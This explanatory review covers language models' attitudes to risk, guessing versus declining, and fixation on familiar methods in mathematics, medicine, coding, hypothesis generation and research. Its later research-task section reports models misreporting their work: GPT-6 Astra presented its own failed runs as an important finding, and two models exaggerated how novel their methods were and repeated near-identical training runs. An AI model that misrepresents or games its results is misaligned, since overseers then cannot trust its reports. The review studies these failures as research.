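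A model's choices also depend heavily on $\kappa$, which varied almost fortyfold. Suppose a safe investment returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The risky one is better for any model with a $\beta$ below 0.0057. The published estimates imply the following choices:

| Model | $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing the risky investment |
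|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | .004 | 1.482 | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | .003 | 0.311 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .009 | 0.039 | 47% |
| Ministral 3 8B | .011 | 0.098 | 38% |

Llama is one of the most risk-averse models tested as measured by $\beta$, yet it takes the risk about half the time on this choice. That rate alone would make it look moderate.

These estimates average over both orders of the two investments because the order strongly affected the models' choices. When both options were identical, GPT-4o almost always picked the same letter, and most of the other models also strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, but it did in every model. The effect was largest in Gemma 4, where the odds typically rose or fell by a factor of about 15. The order of the models'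 preferences was much more stable than their strength. If a model preferred A to B and B to C, it almost always preferred A to C.

### What "innate" can mean here

Buchanan and Foster call these preferences innate, by which they mean that a finished model shows them when its instructions don't specify an attitude to risk. All twelve models had already been through post-training, so the preferences could come from pretraining, post-training or architecture. The cross-tuning experiments described earlier don't show which, because their results for loss aversion and the certainty effect were inconsistent.

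Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning experiment rules out the possibility that the architecture fixes a model's attitude to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on investment choices, adjusting its weights until the log-odds between the two answer letters matched those of an investor with a chosen $\beta$. They then estimated $\beta$ again on new pairs of investments.

| Version | Target $\beta$ | Measured $\beta$ | $\kappa$ |
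|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | .009 | 0.039 |
| Nearly risk-neutral | .0001 | .000087 | 1.001 |
| Moderately risk-averse | .0045 | .00456 | 0.719 |

The same network can evidently be trained to show different levels of risk aversion. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. The published standard errors contradict this, but the misses are too small to matter in practice. Training also made the model far more decisive. In the example above, the nearly risk-neutral version would choose the risky investment 99% of the time, up from 47%.

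Both targets were less cautious than the model's default, so the experiment doesn't show how easily training could make it more cautious. The new pairs also had the same format as the training pairs. A model that has learned a formula for comparing investments may not apply it to a medical decision or a business plan, or even to the same investments when it can reason in writing first.

### Guessing or declining to answer

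A model takes a different kind of risk when it meets a question it can't reliably answer, since it can either guess or decline. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and declining earns nothing. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so guessing pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If a wrong answer loses no points, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. On 100 questions where its chance of being right is 20%, guessing every time earns 20 points on average under the first rule and loses 220 under the second.

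*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so developers who tune their models to do well on them encourage guessing. The paper proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. It also attributes some errors to pretraining, because some facts appear so rarely in the training text that even a well-trained base model will get many of them wrong. On this account, pretraining leaves gaps in what the model knows, and post-training affects whether it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

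Fine-tuning examples can have a similar effect. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to imitate the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. The same pretrained network learns to produce plausible guesses if those answers are specific and it had no way of knowing them, and learns to decline if they are "I don't know".

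Neither habit necessarily reflects an attitude to risk. A model that only maximizes its average score will always guess when mistakes carry no penalty and will often decline when the penalty is large. To test for risk aversion, one would have to state the penalty and check whether the model declines even when its chance of being right is high enough to justify a guess. One would also need a good estimate of that chance, because a model that underestimates it would look risk-averse.

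A model can also become more cautious with money while becoming more willing to answer questions. In the 2024 experiment, the starting model declined to describe its attitude to risk 29 times out of 180, while the combined version, which staked the least, declined only once. That question has no correct answer, so it doesn't test guessing.

In practical tasks, a cautious forecast is easy to confuse with a refusal to forecast. Ouyang and colleagues had their models read transcripts of calls between company managers and investors and predict how each company's capital spending would change, on a scale from −1 for a large cut to 1 for a large increase. The starting model averaged 0.124 and the combined version 0.001, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. However, they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as 0, so the combined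 version may have been declining to forecast instead of predicting flat spending. Counting the two replies separately would show which it was.

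## Testing whether a model will leave an established procedure

A model that takes risks with money can still solve every problem the same way. To test for this, researchers take a problem with a well-known solution and change it so that the usual method fails or a shorter one works. They then check whether the model switches methods.

The idea goes back to experiments the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. People had to measure out a set amount of water using three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, one can fill the largest jar and pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles like this, people got one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much shorter, and many people missed it. In another puzzle, with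 jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the practised method gives 42, while 28 − 3 is correct. When a practised method keeps people from seeing a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for "attitude" or "setting".

Luchins could blame practice when people missed the short solutions, because those who hadn't practised usually found them. The equivalent for a language model is to test the same network before and after a stage of training. Most of the evidence comes from tests of finished models, which can show that a model has a fixed habit but not which stage of training produced it.

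### Altered mathematics problems

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies the test to MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each problem it uses, it makes a simple change that leaves the original method working and, separately, a hard change that makes the method fail. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), the changes apply only to problems at the collection's highest difficulty level.

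Suppose the original problem asks for the smallest value of $x + 9/x$ when $x$ is positive. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the answer is 6. The two kinds of change might then look like this:

| Version | Expression | Condition | Usual method gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $x + 9/x$ | $x > 0$ | 6 | 6 |
| Simple change | $x + 16/x$ | $x > 0$ | 8 | 8 |
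| Hard change | $x + 16/x$ | $x \ge 5$ | 8 | 8.2 |

The usual method fails on the last version because the expression equals 8 only when $x$ is 4, which the new condition rules out. Wrong answers also help show how the model approached the problem. A model that answers 6 has probably reproduced the original solution from memory. One that answers 8 has applied the usual method without checking the condition, and any other wrong answer is probably an ordinary mistake.

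Accuracy alone doesn't separate these cases. A drop from the original problems to the simple versions suggests memorised answers, but a drop from the simple to the hard versions is ambiguous, because the hard changes in *MATH-Perturb* also require more advanced skills. If a model scores 85% on the simple versions and 65% on the hard ones, the 20-point gap could come from fixation, difficulty or both. If only 15 of the 35 wrong answers per hundred hard problems match what the old method would give, fixation can explain at most 15 points of the gap.

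The simple versions also help reveal the opposite fault, treating every problem as if it contained a trap. A model with this fault might do well on the hard versions, but it would waste effort on the simple ones or get them wrong.

### Overriding what the user has said

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) modified well-known puzzles and problems from MATH500 and AIME so that solving them required departing from the familiar reasoning. They found that reasoning models often override conditions the user has clearly stated and fall back on the habitual solution. In one classic puzzle, for example, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time. If a user says the boat has room for all three, a model with this habit might still describe seven crossings when one is enough.

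Jang and colleagues sort these failures into interpretation overload, input distrust and partial instruction attention. In the ferry example, a model might go through several readings of the question until it reaches the familiar one, conclude that the user made a mistake, or take in only part of the description.

Distrusting the input is sometimes reasonable, because people mistype famous puzzles. If most users who enter an altered version have misremembered the original, they will usually want the familiar answer. A good reply would solve the problem as stated and mention the likely mistake. Giving the familiar answer is clearly a fault when the user has made the change explicit.

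This kind of test also raises the question of obedience. A model may keep to a method because it is used to it or because the user asked for it, and the right response depends on which:

| What the user says | If the familiar method works | If the familiar method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the method | Use it | Find another |
| Use the familiar method | Use it | Point out the problem |
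| Don't use the familiar method | Use another | Use another |

A model that keeps using a failing method is fixated if the user has said nothing about the method. If the user asked for that method, the model may be following the instruction, and if the user ruled it out, the model is following habit instead of the instruction. The problems in Jang and colleagues' work come closest to that last case, because the stated conditions exclude the familiar solution.

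Instruction tuning rewards a model for doing what users say, so it could make the model quicker to drop a method the user has ruled out but slower to question a bad method the user has prescribed. A single score for "flexibility" would average these two effects and might show no change.

### When the usual answer is the right one

Many methods become familiar because they work, and a doctor who considers the most common diagnosis first will usually be right. Whether the doctor should stay with that diagnosis depends on how strong the evidence against it is. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms have a common disease and five have a rare one. If a test result is ten times as likely with the rare disease, a patient with that result has only a 34% chance of having that disease, so the common diagnosis is still the better guess. If the result is 30 times as likely with the rare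 disease, the chance rises to 61%, and staying with the common diagnosis would be a mistake.

*MedEinst* (2026) tests language models for the Einstellung effect in medical diagnosis, using cases where a key piece of evidence should change the conclusion. It also examines how DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B went wrong. Sometimes a model's written reasoning never mentioned the key evidence. In other cases, the model mentioned it but chose the most likely diagnosis anyway, without seriously trying to rule that diagnosis out. Advanced models such as GPT-5 sometimes invented a medical mechanism to make the contradictory evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

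These failures need different remedies. To keep the model from overlooking evidence, *MedEinst* proposes making it list all the evidence before it reasons. To stop it dismissing contradictory findings, the paper has the model build a graph for each patient and use it to reason both for and against each diagnosis. The invented mechanisms suggest that greater reasoning ability doesn't necessarily help, since a capable model can use it to defend its first answer. A model may also take account of evidence without writing about it, so an omission from the written reasoning doesn't prove that the model missed the evidence.

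### Default programming languages

Programming offers a similar test, because a model given a project description usually has to choose a language. According to *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), models used Python for 90% to 97% of their solutions to benchmark tasks. Python is easy to read and widely known, so it is mostly a sensible default for short exercises.

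The study then described projects that needed high performance, for which languages such as C, C++ and Rust are better suited. Python was still the most used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. In the other 17, another language was used as much as Python or more, so the models did not always default to Python. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek LLM each favoured Python for four of their five projects. These three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current coding models may choose differently.

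*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* gives a reason to doubt that the amount of Python in the pretraining data explains the models' preference for it. Developers train on large archives of code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and Python has not historically been the most used language there. It did not have the most contributors on the site until 2024. If the models had simply copied the proportions in the archives, we would expect more variety in the languages they choose.

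Post-training might have strengthened the preference, since many coding exercises and benchmarks use Python. The models' developers rarely disclose their data, so outsiders can't check this directly, but they could give the same project descriptions to each published stage of an open model such as Olmo 3. If the base model chose C++ for a fast network server and the instruct version chose Python, post-training would be responsible. Explicitly requesting C++ would then show whether the preference was only a default. The lighthouse stories described earlier may be a similar default, since the requests left the subject open.

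### Hypotheses judged by scientists

In science, the established procedure is often to predict that an effect exists, so proposing that it doesn't means departing from what the field expects. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared language models' hypotheses with those of working scientists and asked the scientists to rate the models' ideas.

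The researchers started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the scientific puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. The researchers removed passages that gave the hypotheses away, then had 26 models propose as many hypotheses as the authors had. Nineteen were chat models without built-in reasoning and seven were reasoning models. Each of the 6,749 participating scientists rated five hypotheses about their own paper for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue them.

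The chat models' hypotheses for a given paper were the most alike. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more varied, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference on this measure between them and the human authors' hypotheses. Two hypotheses can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even if their ideas differ. The researchers partly addressed this by measuring how far each hypothesis moved from its own puzzle and background. They found the same pattern with other embedding models.

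The result agrees with the Little Alchemy 2 study, in which reasoning models also explored more widely. But neither study compares versions of the same network. Bao and colleagues report that size alone doesn't explain the difference, but the reasoning models may also be newer or have different training data.

All 26 models proposed null hypotheses far less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers, and reasoning did not close the gap. These figures count only substantive null hypotheses, where the scientist predicts no effect, and exclude the formal "no effect" assumption in a statistical test. Research agents that could search the web also rarely proposed one, although a search could have found the earlier work that makes a null hypothesis interesting.

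Researchers proposed a null in only 0.8% of cases, so predicting an effect is an excellent default. A better test of fixation is whether models depart from that default in the right places. They were slightly more likely than usual to propose a null when the researchers had, but in 90.6% of these cases no model did. The researchers may have had the advantage of knowing preliminary results that pointed to a null. Giving the models the paper's introduction did not remove the gap, though an introduction doesn't contain everything the researchers had learned in the laboratory.

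### Where the missing nulls might come from

Bao and colleagues suggest that pretraining data is one cause. Scientists publish positive findings much more often than null ones, so null findings are rare in that data. Post-training may also contribute, because preference tuning can make a model too agreeable. To test this, the researchers compared base models with instruction-tuned ones and found that the base models did not consistently propose more nulls.

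This kind of comparison can separate the stages of training, and the result counts against post-training as the main cause, though not decisively. If a base model proposed a null in one paper per thousand and its tuned version in one per two thousand, post-training would have halved the rate. But in a sample of 1,000 papers, the two models together would probably propose only one or two nulls, too few to show the difference. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining data and architecture, because the two versions share both.

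Training on the scientists' ratings could also make models conservative. In a statistical model of which hypotheses the scientists were willing to pursue, a hypothesis's probability of being true had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.12 for its novelty. A developer who tuned an AI model on that willingness would therefore mostly reward it for safe ideas. This resembles typicality bias, except that the scientists may have good reasons for their preference, since a failed experiment can waste months of work.

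Bao and colleagues also used the same ratings to train a Qwen model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. On novelty, their biology version was right 69% of the time. For comparison, reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another on 61% of pairs, although they were judging papers as a whole. Using such a model to reward novelty separately from probability might make a hypothesis generator more adventurous, but Bao and colleagues did not try this.

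### Reused ideas in research tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested newer models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models met the group's standard for employees on any of the tasks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

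Relying on a first attempt is close to the Einstellung effect, since a tolerable idea ends the search for a better one. But a weak research result can have other causes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the group's criteria on average. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This was a failure to question its own procedure, which has little to do with a shortage of ideas.

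In a larger test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) explicitly asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. The comparison was a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

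The models returned to known methods even though the task was to find a new one, which looks like fixation. But newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training also failed to match it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. If a model can't make a good idea work when it already knows the idea, its score is weak evidence of how willing it was to look for one.

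### Open problems in mathematics

Over the same months, AI systems produced a great deal of new mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. During those six months, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

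djbinder found no sign that the systems mainly search for counterexamples, which can succeed without any new method. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for a large set of results that OpenAI released in October. The company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which 78 (21%) were counterexamples. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.

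Many of these results may still use familiar ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from another field. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

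A model can reuse an existing idea and still do something original with it. Reuse counts as fixation only if it gets in the way of a better approach. The reuse that Hong observed is therefore weaker evidence of conservatism than it first appears, although the resulting work also fell short of the standard.

### Why ability and readiness can come apart

The research tasks and the mathematics involve different models and different skills, so this is not a controlled comparison. A single model could still produce both results, because a model can be able to find something new without tending to look for it.

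Suppose a model always takes the approach that seems most likely to give an acceptable result. On an ordinary research task, a familiar approach might seem to have a 70% chance of doing so and an unfamiliar one 20%, so the model takes the familiar one. On a famous open problem, where mathematicians have already tried the obvious approaches, the familiar one might have a 0.1% chance and the unfamiliar one 1%, so the model takes the unfamiliar one. It would look conservative on the first task and inventive on the second, even though its ability and attitude hadn't changed. Open problems therefore test ability well but reveal little about a model's readiness to leave an established procedure, because whoever chose the problem has already ruled out the easy alternative.

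Feedback also differs. A computer can often check whether a proof is complete, and OpenAI supplied complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of the results that Leech and colleagues describe. When a check shows that its first attempt failed, a model has a reason to try another. No comparable check shows that a research plan is mediocre, and the model's own judgement may not help, because a model that overrates the novelty of its first idea will have little reason to look for a second. When Bao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to rate hypotheses for novelty on a nine-point scale, it gave an average of 7.30 to those from language models and 6.20 to those from the human authors. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support that preference.

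The way people count results widens the contrast. If a model tries an unusual approach in 2% of its attempts and that approach works half the time, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding this way, and 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Long reasoning can have a similar effect within a single attempt, because the model has time to drop one idea and try another. Giving a model many problems also gives it more chances to succeed. OpenAI's model produced no published result on about nine in ten of the problems it received, and a count of solved problems leaves these out, whereas Epoch AI's averages include every failure.

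A hint can help to show whether a model is unable to find another method or just doesn't look for one. Investigators would give the model altered problems, first without comment and then with a warning that the usual method doesn't work. The warning wouldn't name the alternative. Suppose the base and instruct versions of a network both solve 40% of the problems without the warning, but with it the instruct version solves 80% and the base version 45%. The instruct version could evidently find other methods but hadn't looked for them before the warning.

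The base version's result would be harder to interpret, because it may lack the ability to find another method, or it may just not treat the warning as an instruction, since it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. A fairer prompt would show it several solved examples in which the usual method fails. The test would also need to give both versions the warning on problems where the usual method still works, to check that the warning doesn't just make them abandon good methods.
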